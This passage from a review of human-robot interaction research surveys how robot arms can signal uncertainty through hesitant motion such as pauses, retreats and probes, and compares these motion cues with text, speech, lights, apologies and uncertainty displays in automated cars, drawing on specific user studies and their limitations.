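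A stricter guarantee would make the arm ask more often. For a 99% guarantee, the designers would have to use the lowest of the 99 recorded probabilities as the cut-off. If that were 0.04, the arm would have to ask even when it gave one screw a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, because both are above the cut-off. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues warn that a robot that asks too often or at the wrong moment may annoy people, while one that asks too rarely may not finish its work. They modelled how willing people in an office are to help a robot, separating differences between individuals from differences in their circumstances. A robot could use such a model to decide whom to ask and when, but its estimate of how likely it is to fail should not depend on whether anyone is free to help.

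Lee (2019), in *Self-assessing and communicating manipulation proficiency through active uncertainty characterization*, proposed that a robot should estimate both how good it is at a task and how sure it is of that estimate. For example, a robot that has succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts and one that has succeeded in 80 of 100 both have a success rate of 80%, but the standard error, a common measure of uncertainty, is about 13 percentage points for the first and 4 for the second. A person might reasonably want to supervise the first robot more closely, but if both robots paused for the same length of time before each attempt, they would look equally unsure. Lee planned experiments on how people's trust in a robot and use of it change with its self-assessment.

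### From the estimate to the movement

Huang's PR2 calculated the probability of each bin and turned its head towards the most likely one. The teacher saw this, placed the object and chose the next example, which changed the robot's estimate. PentoRob worked in a similar way, except that people corrected it by speaking. With the PR2, this exchange failed where it depended on the teacher noticing how fast the head moved.

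Movement might show a robot's remaining options more easily than its level of confidence. An arm that cannot determine which of two screws to take could move towards one, stop, move towards the other, and then wait between them. A co-worker could then see both options and point to the right one. The arm would need a different movement if it had identified the right screw but predicted that it would drop it, since pointing would not help.

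## Grades of hesitation built from measured features of motion, 2025–2026

A robot arm hesitating between two screws could waver once or five times, and draw back by a finger's width or a hand's length. PentoRob waited longer when it was less sure, but most earlier robots had only one hesitant movement, which they either made or didn't. Research groups in Colorado and Singapore have since looked for the features of motion that a programmer should increase or decrease to make an arm look more hesitant. Both groups started from a vocabulary that came from dance.

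### A vocabulary from dance

*Laban Movement Analysis* is a system for describing how people move, which the choreographer Rudolf Laban introduced in the 1940s. It has four categories. Body covers which parts move, Space covers where they go, and Shape covers how the body changes its form, for example by rising, spreading or retreating. Effort covers the manner of the movement and has four factors, each a scale between two extremes:

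| Effort factor | Extremes | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Strong or light | Force |
| Time | Sudden or sustained | Urgency |
| Space | Direct or indirect | Attention to the surroundings |
| Flow | Bound or free | How tightly the mover controls the movement |

Two people can knock on a door with the same arm along the same path, one with a strong, sudden movement and the other with a light, sustained one.

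Even experts find Effort hard to judge. In *Assessing the reliability of the Laban Movement Analysis system* (2019), Bernardet, Fdili Alaoui and colleagues showed 18 certified analysts pairs of clips in which a dancer knocked on a door or gave directions, once neutrally and once with a single quality changed, and asked them to name the change. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, the analysts' first answers scored 0.47. Agreement rose to 0.68 when the researchers used whichever of each analyst's two answers best matched everyone else's. Even with this generous scoring, agreement on Effort was only 0.46, the lowest of the four aspects tested. Bernardet and colleagues suggest that analysts' own movement habits influence what they see.

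A robot arm has no setting for "bound" or "light", so whoever programs it also has to decide which measurable property of the movement each word refers to.

### An arm that keeps backing up

*Employing Laban Shape for Generating Emotionally and Functionally Expressive Trajectories* (Bangalore Raghu, Lohrmann and colleagues, 2025) defines Time, Space, Flow and Weight for the Franka Emika Panda, a research arm with seven joints. Time is the duration of the movement, and Space is whether the path is straight or curved. Flow depends on how many points the path has to pass through, and Weight on whether the joints near the hand move freely. The arm also takes a posture for each expression, based on Laban's Shape category. It curls into a rough semicircle to look sad, and leans forward with its hand pointing down to look shy.

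They designed two hesitant motions with the same posture as the shy one. In both, the arm moved slowly and kept backing up along its path before going on. It followed straight lines in the *spoke-like* version and curves in the *arc-like* version.

Forty-nine people watched videos of the two hesitant motions and four others (happy, sad, shy and angry). They rated both hesitant motions as less competent than the happy, sad and shy ones. The spoke-like hesitant motion differs from the shy one only in its added retreats, which makes this comparison the most informative. Adding the retreats lowered ratings of competence (p = 0.0077), intelligence (p = 0.0044) and likeability (p = 0.022).

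However, viewers rated the angry motion, which was quick and direct, about as incompetent as the hesitant ones, so low competence ratings are not specific to hesitation.

Bangalore Raghu and colleagues wanted the movement to convey how likely the robot was to succeed at its task. The Singapore researchers later summarised the result in *Anatomy of Uncertainty* as a drop in both perceived competence and perceived chance of success. But the original questionnaire didn't ask about the chance of success, and the arm had no task. It only moved through a few points in the air and returned to where it had started. Viewers might well expect an arm that looks incompetent to fail, but the study didn't test this.

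Participants also named, in their own words, the three expressions that each motion best conveyed. The researchers converted these answers into standard scores for pleasantness, intensity and dominance. The hesitant motions scored lowest on dominance and higher on intensity than the shy one. The scores show that participants could tell the motions apart, but not how many thought the arm was unsure.

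### Three grades, taught by hand

For *Dance2Hesitate*, the Colorado laboratory then had 11 dancers guide a Panda robot arm by hand from a fixed starting posture towards a Jenga tower with slight, significant and extreme hesitancy. The 66 recordings, an average of two per dancer at each grade, include the angle, speed and torque of every joint and the position and orientation of the robot's hand. Three more dancers joined for the camera recordings, in which all 14 reached for the tower with their own arms and also expressed extreme hesitancy with their whole bodies.

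Because the start and the target never change, any differences between the robot recordings should come from the grade of hesitancy or the dancer's style. The tower may also matter, since there is an obvious reason to be cautious around something that a careless touch would knock down. People might hesitate differently over a screw.

The labels record what the researchers asked the dancers to perform. The researchers have not yet tested what observers perceive, so a viewer might not be able to put the three grades in order, and one dancer's "slight" could look like another's "significant". The dancers could also watch other demonstrations for about ten minutes to get used to how the robot moved, so some of the similarity between their recordings may come from imitation.

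The researchers suggest training a program on the recordings as a "hesitancy slider" that would generate any degree of hesitation between the grades. The slider's scale would have to come from observers' ratings, because a motion halfway between two recordings may not look halfway between them in hesitancy. They also propose recording actors and puppeteers, to separate signs of hesitation that anyone would produce from those specific to dance.

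### Commitment and vigilance

*Anatomy of Uncertainty*, a paper from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, works in the opposite direction, starting with a theory of what an uncertain robot has to decide and deriving movements from it. In this theory, the robot must choose at every moment whether to move towards or away from its goal, and how much of its movement to devote to finding out more.

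They call these two choices *commitment* (C) and *vigilance* (V), and each runs from −1 to 1. Commitment is high when the robot presses on, zero when it stops and negative when it withdraws. Vigilance is high when the robot keeps checking and low when it fixes on the target and carries on. Five states have their own places on this map:

| State | C | V | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 | −1 | Goes straight to the goal |
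| Curiosity | 1 | 1 | Approaches while looking from several angles |
| Hesitance | About 0 | About 0 | Advances, stops and partly withdraws, perhaps repeatedly |
| Fear | −1 | 1 | Pulls back abruptly and keeps watch |
| Inactivity | −1 | −1 | Neither acts nor checks |

The researchers arrange the states from least to most uncertain, but they also define each state by how well the robot thinks it can deal with the situation. A fearful robot thinks it can't, so a display of fear mixes uncertainty with something close to incapability. A robot can be quite uncertain without having anything to fear, for example when an arm can't tell two screws apart.

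To connect the map to Laban's vocabulary, the researchers give strong Weight, sudden Time, bound Flow and direct Space a value of 1, and their opposites −1. Then

C = c₁ × Weight + c₂ × Time

V = v₁ × Flow − v₂ × Space

where c₁ and c₂ are positive and add up to 1, as do v₁ and v₂.

The formula can be tested on the Colorado group's spoke-like motion, whose settings were strong, sustained, bound and direct. If all the weights are 0.5, C = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and V = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is the correct point for hesitance. But the shy and sad motions had the same four settings, so the formula places them at the same point, whatever the weights. Viewers rated both as more competent than the hesitant motion. The formula has no term for retreats, the only change that turned the shy motion into the hesitant one.

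Fear causes another difficulty, because C can reach −1 only if the movement is light and sustained, yet the researchers' fearful arm jerks backwards. They account for this by saying that real behaviour mixes the pure states, so several combinations of Effort can express the same state. A programmer therefore needs something more definite than Effort to work from.

### Progress and bearing

The geometry is more definite. Any movement of the gripper has one part along the straight line to the object it will pick up and another part across that line. The part along the line changes only the distance to the object, and the researchers use its speed, the *task-progress rate*, to express commitment. The part across the line changes only the direction from the gripper to the object, and they use the speed at which this direction turns, the *target-bearing rate*, to express vigilance.

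If the gripper is at distance d and moves with speed s at an angle φ to the line, then

progress = s × cos φ

bearing change = s × sin φ / d

Suppose the gripper is 0.5 metres from a screw and moves at 0.1 metres per second, 60 degrees off the line:

- Progress is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 metres per second.
- The sideways speed is 0.1 × 0.866 = 0.087 metres per second. Dividing by the distance gives a bearing change of about 0.17 radians per second, or 10 degrees per second.

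At that moment, the gripper is approaching the screw at 5 centimetres per second while circling it, which is the pattern for curiosity. At half the distance, the same movement would give the same progress but twice the bearing change, because a sideways step changes the angle to the screw more at close range.

The split is exact, and a controller can change either part without changing the other. The theory's psychological half is less certain. For example, an onlooker might think a circling gripper was steering around an obstacle and see no vigilance in it.

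The researchers also require the gripper always to point at the object, which keeps the object in view of the robot's wrist camera. They also expect people to see the gripper as a face and the camera as its eyes, so that a sideways movement looks like someone leaning over to see an object from another side.

### Five building blocks

Progress can be positive, zero or negative, and the bearing either changes or stays the same. That makes six combinations:

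| | Bearing stays the same | Bearing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Moving closer | Approach | Approach and probe together |
| Same distance | Pause | Probe |
| Moving away | Retreat | Retreat and probe together |

The basic movements are approach, pause, retreat and *probe*. In a probe, the gripper moves around the object at a constant distance. The other two cells combine these basic movements.

The fifth building block, a *twitch*, doesn't appear in the table because the gripper stays where it is. The arm moves its joints while the gripper keeps pointing at the object. A large, slow twitch looks like a tilt of the head, and a small, fast one looks like a shiver. Kwon's robot needed a seventh joint to raise its elbow in a similar way, but an arm with six joints can usually manage a head tilt, because the gripper is free to roll around the line along which it points.

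The researchers then chose eleven features to measure. They counted the pauses and retreats and measured how long each pause lasted and how far each retreat went. They also recorded the peak acceleration of approaches and retreats, the angles of horizontal and vertical probes, the angle and speed of head tilts, and the size of shivers. If the object's position is known, a robot can calculate all eleven from its joint sensors.

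A pause has the same measurements whatever its cause, because the robot's progress and change in bearing are both zero. Viewers have to interpret a pause from the movements before and after it, so the test used whole sequences.

### Four movements and 55 viewers

The researchers first tried their movements on a real arm, a seven-jointed Kinova Gen3, with three professional movement experts as judges. The experts' comments led to changes such as the shiver in the fearful movement. For the main study, the researchers made animations in which the arm travelled from the same starting point to just short of the same object, with these settings:

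| Feature | Confident | Curious | Hesitant | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak approach acceleration (m/s²) | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Number of pauses | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Length of each pause | 1.67 s | 1.25 s | 1.67 s | 1.25 s |
| Total time paused | 1.7 s | 2.5 s | 8.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Number of retreats | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Length of each retreat | None | None | 5 cm | 6 cm |
| Peak retreat acceleration (m/s²) | None | None | 0.6 | 2 |
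| Horizontal probe | None | 20° | None | None |
| Shiver | None | None | None | 6° |

The hesitant arm backed away by 15 centimetres in total and the fearful arm by only 6, although in theory fear involves more withdrawal than hesitance. Viewers had to recognise fear mainly from the shiver and the abruptness of the retreat.

Fifty-five people completed the online survey, most of them in their twenties. The four clips played together in a loop. Participants first described each movement in their own words, then chose from confident, curious, hesitant, fearful, "none" and "other". The intended state was the most popular choice for every movement, with 47 votes for confident (85%), 29 for curious (53%), 34 for hesitant (62%) and 38 for fearful (69%).

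Thirteen people thought the curious arm was hesitant, and 14 thought the hesitant arm was fearful. The researchers attribute these mistakes to shared features, since the curious and hesitant arms both paused repeatedly, and the hesitant and fearful arms both paused and retreated. These mistakes would matter at a workbench, where it makes sense to leave a curious arm alone while it gathers information but to give a hesitant one the answer. A co-worker who thinks the arm is afraid might step back instead of pointing to the right screw.

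### Could viewers have worked it out by elimination?

If the 55 viewers had chosen at random among the six answers, each intended state would have received about 9 votes. The researchers acknowledge that this baseline is too low, because viewers saw all four clips at once and could match labels by elimination. If they had recognised only the confident arm and assigned the other three labels at random, about a third of them, or 18, would have labelled each remaining clip correctly. All three results are well above 18.

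If viewers also recognised the fearful arm and guessed at random between "curious" and "hesitant" for the remaining two, they would give 27 or 28 correct answers, barely fewer than the 29 for the curious arm. But more than twice as many people called that arm curious as called it hesitant, which would be unlikely if they were guessing.

The written descriptions are better evidence, because people wrote them before seeing the list of answers. The most frequent words were "confident", "curious" and "scared" for three of the movements, and "confused" for the hesitant one. "Confused" is arguably closer to uncertainty than "hesitant", because it implies that the robot doesn't know something. But viewers could still compare the four movements, which a co-worker watching one arm make a single movement can't do.

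In *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots*, Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban (2026) gave viewers a much longer list of 20 emotion families. They showed 100 people clips of Reachy Mini, a desktop robot with a moving head and antennae but no facial expressions. Participants judged one clip at a time and picked the intended family 30.5% of the time overall, with 39.8% for fear and 62.2% for interest. This suggests that the short list in Singapore may have helped people recognise fear. Despite the longer list, people recognised interest, the nearest match to curiosity, at least as often as others had recognised the curious arm. Reachy Mini also made sounds and had a different body, so the comparison is rough.

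The Singapore list left out several ordinary explanations for an arm that stops and draws back, such as a fault or giving way, as Moon's arm did when it withdrew. Viewers could write in another state under "other", but giving way was an unlikely explanation because nobody in the animations was reaching for the object. The study therefore shows that people can tell hesitation from confidence, curiosity and fear, but not whether they can tell it from giving way or a fault.

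### Turning one feature up or down

In the second part of the study, the same people compared pairs of clips that differed in one feature. They said which clip expressed the state more intensely, or that both did so equally, or that neither did. Thirteen of the 20 comparisons had a clear winner after the researchers corrected for the number of tests:

| State | What made it look more intense | Votes for and against |
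|---|---|---|
| Confident | Higher approach acceleration (1.5 against 0.5 m/s²) | 49 to 1 |
| Confident | Shorter pause (0.625 against 2.5 s) | 46 to 2 |
| Curious | Head tilt (40° against none) | 36 to 7 |
| Curious | Wider vertical probe (30° against 15°) | 36 to 10 |
| Curious | Wider horizontal probe (27° against 10°) | 36 to 12 |
| Hesitant | More retreats (5 against 1) | 54 to 1 |
| Hesitant | Longer retreats (15 against 3 cm) | 42 to 8 |
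| Hesitant | Lower approach acceleration (0.025 against 0.075 m/s²) | 37 to 5 |
| Hesitant | Longer pauses (2.5 against 0.625 s) | 36 to 5 |
| Fearful | More retreats (2 against 0) | 45 to 3 |
| Fearful | Longer pauses (2.5 against 0.625 s) | 37 to 6 |
| Fearful | Lower approach acceleration (0.025 against 0.1 m/s²) | 37 to 7 |
| Fearful | More pauses (4 against 2) | 32 to 12 |

The number of retreats had the strongest effect, with all but one of the 55 people agreeing that five looked more hesitant than one. The seven changes that failed were:

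- pause length, approach acceleration and the speed of the head tilt for the curious arm;
- head tilt and retreat acceleration for the hesitant arm;
- shiver size and retreat acceleration for the fearful arm.

More retreats, longer pauses and a gentler approach made the arm look both more hesitant and more frightened. The abrupt retreat and the shiver were meant to distinguish the two states, but changing the strength of either had no significant effect. They may still help people recognise fear, because each comparison was between two strengths of the feature, such as shivers of 8 and 12 degrees, and not between motion with and without it.

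Abruptness may have failed because the abrupt movement ends so quickly. If an arm speeds up for half of a 6-centimetre retreat and brakes for the other half, the retreat takes about 0.7 seconds at the lower acceleration and 0.35 at the higher one. Lengthening the fearful arm's four pauses adds 7.5 seconds. The researchers make the same point about brief movements, and note that small ones may be hard to see in a video.

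Duration might also explain most of the successes. All ten changes that worked for confidence, hesitance and fear also made the movement longer or shorter, and the longer version always looked less confident, more hesitant or more fearful. Viewers could have judged these pairs just by how long the arm took to arrive. Duration can't fully explain the effect of pauses, since Zhou's arm looked less confident with a pause even when the movement took no longer overall. A fair test of retreats would compare five retreats with one in clips of equal length.

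However, longer pauses and gentler approaches did not affect how curious the arm looked, while wider viewing angles and head tilts did. This is the best support for treating vigilance as separate from commitment, because people responded to the sideways movement and not to the delay.

The features are hard to rank by strength because the researchers changed some much more than others. They increased retreats fivefold and shivers by half. In 14 of the 20 pairs, both listed settings differ from the original movement, although the paper describes each pair as an original beside a variant. For example, the two confident arms accelerated 5 and 15 times as hard as the one in the first part. The comparisons show whether to increase or decrease a feature, but not how the impression changes between settings.

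### A real arm and a video of it

Animations also lack the size and closeness of a real robot. Tashiro and colleagues' experiment with the board game Geister compared a physical arm with recordings of it. Players protect their good ghosts and try to get their opponent to capture their evil ones. Only the owner of a piece can see which kind it is, so players have a reason to hide their intentions.

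The researchers first studied 29 moves from ordinary games between four men. Players paused for less time before letting go of a good ghost than an evil one (p < 0.05), and tended to pull their hand away faster (p < 0.1). The researchers then asked eight men to show openly whether they wanted the piece captured. Among those whose speed clearly differed between the two kinds of ghost, most pulled away faster from the evil ones, which they wanted the opponent to take. A faster withdrawal could therefore indicate either a good or an evil ghost, depending on whether the player was hiding his intention or showing it.

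When the robot arm withdrew faster after placing a piece, viewers who watched it in person thought it looked more alive (p < 0.05). On video, the faster withdrawal had no significant effect on how alive the arm looked, but viewers thought more strongly that it wanted its piece captured (p < 0.05). This matches what the players had done when they showed their intentions.

Tashiro and colleagues conclude that a robot's physical presence strengthens the impressions its movement makes. This is plausible, but their results don't establish it. The effect was significant in person and not on video, but its size may differ only slightly between the two, and the researchers report no direct test of the difference. The viewers had also seen the arm's movements in person before they watched the video.

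Participants also rated how hesitant the arm looked, and the paper reports no significant effect on that rating, even from a longer stop before lifting the piece. In the Singapore study, longer pauses clearly made the arm look more hesitant. The paper's ten viewers may have been too few to show the effect. Where the arm stops may also matter, because an arm that stops with its gripper around a piece could be securing its grip, which can't explain a stop in mid-air.

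### From real doubt to a number of retreats

The Colorado researchers told dancers how much hesitancy to show, and the Singapore researchers chose their settings by hand, so the arms' hesitation did not reflect any uncertainty in the robots. The Singapore model does not yet calculate how many times a robot should pause or retreat when its camera's view is unclear. PentoRob, whose movements were much simpler, did have such a rule.

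The Singapore researchers propose using the uncertainty estimates from the robot's vision software. Uncertainty can be *epistemic*, which comes from a lack of information and shrinks as the robot learns more, or *aleatoric*, which comes from noise that remains however much it learns. The kind of uncertainty could help determine how the robot moves. If another view might settle which screw is which, a probe would show the robot's uncertainty and also help to reduce it by giving the camera a new angle. If no view would settle it, the arm would do better to hesitate so that a person might step in.

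The hesitant arm also stood still for 6.7 seconds longer than the confident one on a single reach. At that rate, hesitating on 20 reaches out of 100 would add more than two minutes in pauses alone, so a robot should reserve its strongest hesitation for doubts that someone can resolve.

Choosing the right strength of hesitation would take more data. A programmer who wanted an arm to look slightly unsure when it had a 70% chance of being right, and very unsure at 50%, would need to know how sure it looks after each number of retreats. The Singapore comparison covered only one retreat and five retreats.

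## Motion compared with speech, lights and displays, 2020–2026

If a robot arm has a 70% chance of being right, a small screen on the arm could show that figure, and a loudspeaker could give the reason for the doubt, such as two screws that look identical to the camera. Movements such as repeated retreats can't express an exact probability, and people often misread the cause of a pause.

The case for movement is mostly practical. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Robots Need Body Language?* that body movements need no extra hardware, can be seen from many angles, and don't depend on a shared language. Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024) write in *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making* that robot arms often have no screen and that factories can be too noisy for speech. A display also gives people something extra to watch, and *Anatomy of Uncertainty* adds that they may have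 to interpret statistical terms.

Both Cohen's and Schömbs's teams compared movement with more explicit signals on the same robot doing the same job.

### Predicting a robot's next move

Cohen and colleagues filmed Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, at a pedestrian crossing and while it was turning, passing someone or setting off. They made 78 clips with different signals, keeping the robot's route the same within each situation. In some clips it leaned towards a turn, stretched forward before moving ahead, or crouched to give way. In others it used lights, written text or a spoken phrase, or combined two signals that either agreed or conflicted.

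210 people each watched ten clips online. After each clip, they chose which of six answers described the robot's next action, then rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in their choice and how much they would trust the robot to move safely around people.

| Signal | Correct predictions | Viewers' confidence in their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 4.7 |
| Body movement | 44% | 4.2 |
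| Lights | 58% | Not stated |
| Speech | 82% | Above 5.5 |
| Text | 88% | Above 5.5 |

Viewers who saw no signal did about as well as random guessing among six answers, which would give 17%. Body movement tripled their accuracy, but text doubled it again.

The test favoured words, however. When the robot's text read "TURNING LEFT", viewers only had to pick "Turn Left" from the list. The researchers had enlarged the display in the videos and introduced the signals beforehand, whereas a pedestrian might see the screen from the side or not read English. They warn that online videos may exaggerate the advantage of explicit signals. They also hadn't optimised the body movements to be easy to interpret.

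Viewers who saw no signal were right 14% of the time but rated their confidence at 4.7 out of 7. Those who saw body movement were right more often and slightly less confident, which is an improvement because viewers without a signal were overconfident. Combining two explicit signals had a less useful effect, raising viewers' confidence to 6.1 without making them more accurate than a single explicit signal did.

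Average trust was about 4.5 with no signal and just above 5 with text or speech, but the differences between signals were not statistically significant. Conflicting signals lowered trust only slightly. Since the robot followed the same route each time, higher trust would not have been better calibrated, except to the extent that announcing turns makes a robot safer to be near.

Spot signalled what it was going to do, and was never uncertain about it, so the study is evidence about communicating intentions. Words might have a smaller advantage for communicating uncertainty, because a degree of doubt is harder to put into words than "left".

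### A slow arm or a picture of the odds

Schömbs and colleagues did study uncertainty. They told participants that an accident at a factory might have made some pills defective. A robot arm checked boxes of pills and expressed how confident it was that each box was safe. In one version, a phone on the gripper showed 100 small pill boxes, some of them bright and the rest grey, so that 19 bright boxes meant 19% confidence. This kind of picture is called an *icon array*. In the other version, the arm expressed its confidence through timing, with a rule adapted from PentoRob's. If c is the robot's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1:

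- it waits above the box for 6 × (1 − c) seconds;
- it carries the box to the package in 10 − 5 × c seconds.

A fully confident robot takes 5 seconds in total. At 90% confidence it takes 6.1 seconds, and at 16% it takes 14.2.

The researchers first asked 60 people online to sort clips into low, high and 100% confidence. About ten people judged each type of signal. Averaging the results within each level gives these figures:

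| Robot's expressed confidence | Correct with icon array | Correct with arm's timing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 50% |
| 91–98% | 77% | 53% |
| 16–23% | 83% | 97% |

Viewers recognised low confidence at least as well from the arm's timing as from the display, but they had trouble telling high confidence from complete confidence. This is because, under the rule, the arm takes only 0.2 to 1 second longer at 91–98% confidence than at 100%, which is hard to notice. A designer could lengthen the delays at high confidence so that the arm slowed noticeably at 95%, but it would then hesitate over nearly every box.

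Most of the effect came from the wait, as it had in the experiment by Terada and colleagues. Viewers were right 66% of the time when only the wait varied, 51% when only the carrying time varied, and 67% when both did.

### Which boxes to ship

In the main experiment, 36 people worked beside the real arm, half with the display and half with the timing. They packed their own box of safe pills next to each box from the robot, then decided whether to ship the package or send it for more testing. Everyone did three sessions of ten packages, with the robot fully confident in one, mostly confident in another and mostly unconfident in the third. Because defective pills could harm someone and testing cost nothing, the researchers counted shipping as correct only at 100% confidence.

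In the session where the robot was always fully confident, 12 of the 18 people in the timing group correctly shipped all ten packages, compared with 7 of 18 in the display group. Six people in the display group changed their minds about a package during this session, and nobody in the timing group did. Several people in the display group were suspicious of a robot that was always 100% confident. Schömbs and colleagues therefore suggest using movement when a robot is repeatedly certain.

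The totals for all three sessions look much less favourable to movement. The timing group shipped an average of 7.0 packages per session and the display group 4.7 (p = 0.002), or about 21 and 14 of the 30 packages. By the researchers' rule only ten should have gone out, so on average the timing group must have shipped at least 11 wrongly and the display group at least 4. Movement did better in the session where every package was fit to ship, but it gave people less reason to stop the others.

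Participants' comments suggest how this happened. Many people in the display group set a threshold, such as shipping only above 95%. People in the timing group tended to describe the robot as either confident or not, and a robot that hesitated for half a second probably looked confident enough. A display is safer when 90% and 100% call for different decisions. For a lower-stakes job, it may be enough to notice that the arm is very unsure.

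After each session, the researchers also asked participants to estimate the robot's average confidence, but the question was worded as "average uncertainty". For the session at 100% confidence, the display group's estimates averaged 76% and the timing group's 88%. This doesn't establish that movement was easier to read, because someone who understood the display perfectly could have answered zero.

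Neither the type of signal nor the level of confidence significantly affected trust in the robot. People could therefore use the signal to make decisions without changing their overall trust, as the robot operators had in 2013. The study cannot show whether this trust was well calibrated, because the researchers chose the confidence values and nobody found out whether the robot had judged any box correctly.

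### How likely is "probably"?

Speech can express a probability, but people don't always agree on what the words mean. In *Expressing uncertainty in Human-Robot interaction*, Bartneck and Moltchanova (2020) asked 297 native English speakers to match 16 phrases, such as "almost certain" and "there is little chance", with percentages. The phrases appeared in sentences, some about a person driving and others about an automated car. The study was meant to help researchers explain risks to the public and no robot spoke in it, but the same problem would arise if a robot used these phrases.

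Bartneck and Moltchanova tested how well they could predict people's answers. They predicted the exact percentage for a given phrase, in steps of ten, about half the time, and came within ten points about 80% of the time. They predicted the exact phrase for a given percentage only about a quarter of the time. This is well above the 6% expected from guessing, but they concluded that people reliably distinguished only between chances above and below even.

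"Probably not" was especially confusing. When the researchers asked about certainty, their model predicted an answer of 30% for the phrase in a sentence about driving and 70% for the phrase alone. Perhaps some people who saw it alone were rating how sure the speaker was that the event wouldn't happen. Bartneck and Moltchanova recommend giving a number alongside the words and avoiding negative phrases.

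A robot that says "I'm probably right" may therefore convey little more than an arm that hesitates. Speech still has the advantage of naming the cause. An arm could pause to get a co-worker's attention and then say, "I can't tell these two screws apart." Neither Schömbs's nor Cohen's experiment tested this combination as a way to express uncertainty.

Even an exact number might not tell people what to do, because they also have to judge whether they would do better than the machine. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn studied this with decision-support software in *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* With guidance about capability added to the uncertainty display, people were better at relying on their own judgement when it was correct. A warning that a robot arm is 60% sure might similarly be more useful to someone who knows that the arm often confuses small screws but rarely drops them.

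### Apologies and bows

A robot's response to a mistake can affect whether people use it again. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks inspired by construction sites, fetching foam bricks and counting them, both done by the robot. The robot showed a glad face and spoke a brief confirmation when it succeeded. When it failed, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for another chance.

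Participants filled in the same trust questionnaire at each stage. Before they worked with the robot, their average score was 65.3 out of 100.

| Moment | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a short time to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

The failures lowered the robot's scores by about 20 points. The scores later recovered by 44% of that loss in the first task and 38% in the second. Every participant received an apology, so how much it contributed to the recovery is uncertain. Some people might have become more forgiving without one by the time they answered the questionnaire again.

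The apology gave participants no evidence that the robot would do better next time, so their trust recovered without any sign of being better calibrated. Ratings of the robot's friendliness and communication recovered more than ratings of its competence, which suggests that participants partly distinguished the apology from evidence of improvement. After one failure, 90% were willing to give the robot another chance, but only 63% were after two, even though it had apologised both times. Several participants who were already sceptical of robots said that on a noisy building site they would rather it corrected the mistake.

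These results came from a face and a voice, so they don't show what movement can do. Maehigashi and Yamada (2025) varied movement in *Interaction Design for AI Interfaces and Robots Incorporating Motion*. In their study, 193 people took turns with a small robot, Sota, to solve arithmetic problems. Sota got all its answers right in the first round, then three out of five wrong in each of the next two. After those mistakes, participants watched a video in which Sota apologised and either kept still or bowed its head. The bow was copied from a person's movement, made at a constant speed, or abrupt.

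Trust fell after the errors whatever the robot did. In the third round, people trusted it more if it had bowed abruptly or at a constant speed than if it had kept still. The human-like bow had no significant advantage over keeping still. This was unexpected, because in the researchers' test with lines opening and closing on a screen, people found abrupt changes unpleasant. Maehigashi and Yamada suggest that human-like movement may have looked out of place on Sota. They didn't ask participants whether it did, but if they are right, copying a person's timing won't always make a robot's movement more effective.

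The robot made the same number of mistakes in every version, so the extra trust it gained by bowing had nothing to do with its ability. In each round, participants chose whether they or the robot should answer five more problems. Those choices could have shown whether people relied on the robot too much, but the paper reports only the trust ratings. Both this experiment and Naderi's studied expressions of regret, and neither robot indicated uncertainty before it made a mistake.

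### When freezing costs more than a wrong guess

The betting experiment by Violette and colleagues is closer to the problem of an uncertain robot. Besides the arm that froze, it included arms that failed in other ways to put the bottle in the bin. The changes in people's betting scores show how much each failure cost the robot:

| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
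| Froze and gave up | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 |

The evidence for a difference between the five failures is weak (p = 0.034, or 0.068 after correcting for the number of tests), but their order should still concern anyone designing a cautious robot. An arm that can't tell which object is the bottle could stop or guess. On these figures, it would lose less of people's confidence by smoothly throwing away the wrong object than by freezing.

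People had some reason to judge the failures differently, since an arm that puts a stapler in the bin has at least shown that it can pick things up. Someone might be right to bet on it if the bottle were the only object on the table. But 42% of those who saw the thermos go into the bin thought the robot had succeeded. They were confident in the robot because they hadn't noticed its mistake, and a pause might have helped them notice.

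The frozen robot also didn't show what it needed, and nobody could help it. People might lose less confidence in a robot that stops and points to two objects, but the experiment didn't include one.

In Naderi's study, later successes did more to restore confidence than any apology was shown to do. After two successful videos, 95% of participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. Those who had first seen it fail without recovering still gave it a lower average score, 3.88 against 4.58 for everyone else. It makes sense to be a little more cautious after seeing a failure, but the researchers operated the arm by remote control, so there was no true success rate to compare with the bets.

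### Taking over from an automated car

Automated cars provide more direct evidence about takeovers, because their drivers sometimes have to take back control within seconds. A *takeover request* signals that they must do so. A car can also give a milder warning of reduced confidence, which *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications* defines as performance that is below its best but still good enough to keep the automation running. In that study, the warning told drivers to be especially alert, and a separate request told them to take over.

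*Automation Transparency* found that uncertainty information helped people in a driving simulator calibrate their trust. They adjusted their behaviour to several levels of uncertainty and took over from the car more safely. They also relied on the car less when its uncertainty was higher, which is better evidence of a benefit than a rise in average trust. But the information increased their workload, as it had for the robot operators in 2013.

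In other simulator research, drivers who saw an uncertainty symbol had more time left before a collision when the automation failed. They also understood better that the automation could fail, yet gave it higher trust ratings. Higher trust therefore doesn't necessarily mean over-reliance if people also know when to watch more closely.

All these drivers got the information from a display. That is a weakness in a car that lets them read or watch films, because they have to keep glancing at the display to notice a change. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) tracked where 215 participants looked in a simulator while they watched entertaining videos and remained responsible for taking over. Engineers have also tried vibration, which a driver can feel without looking up.

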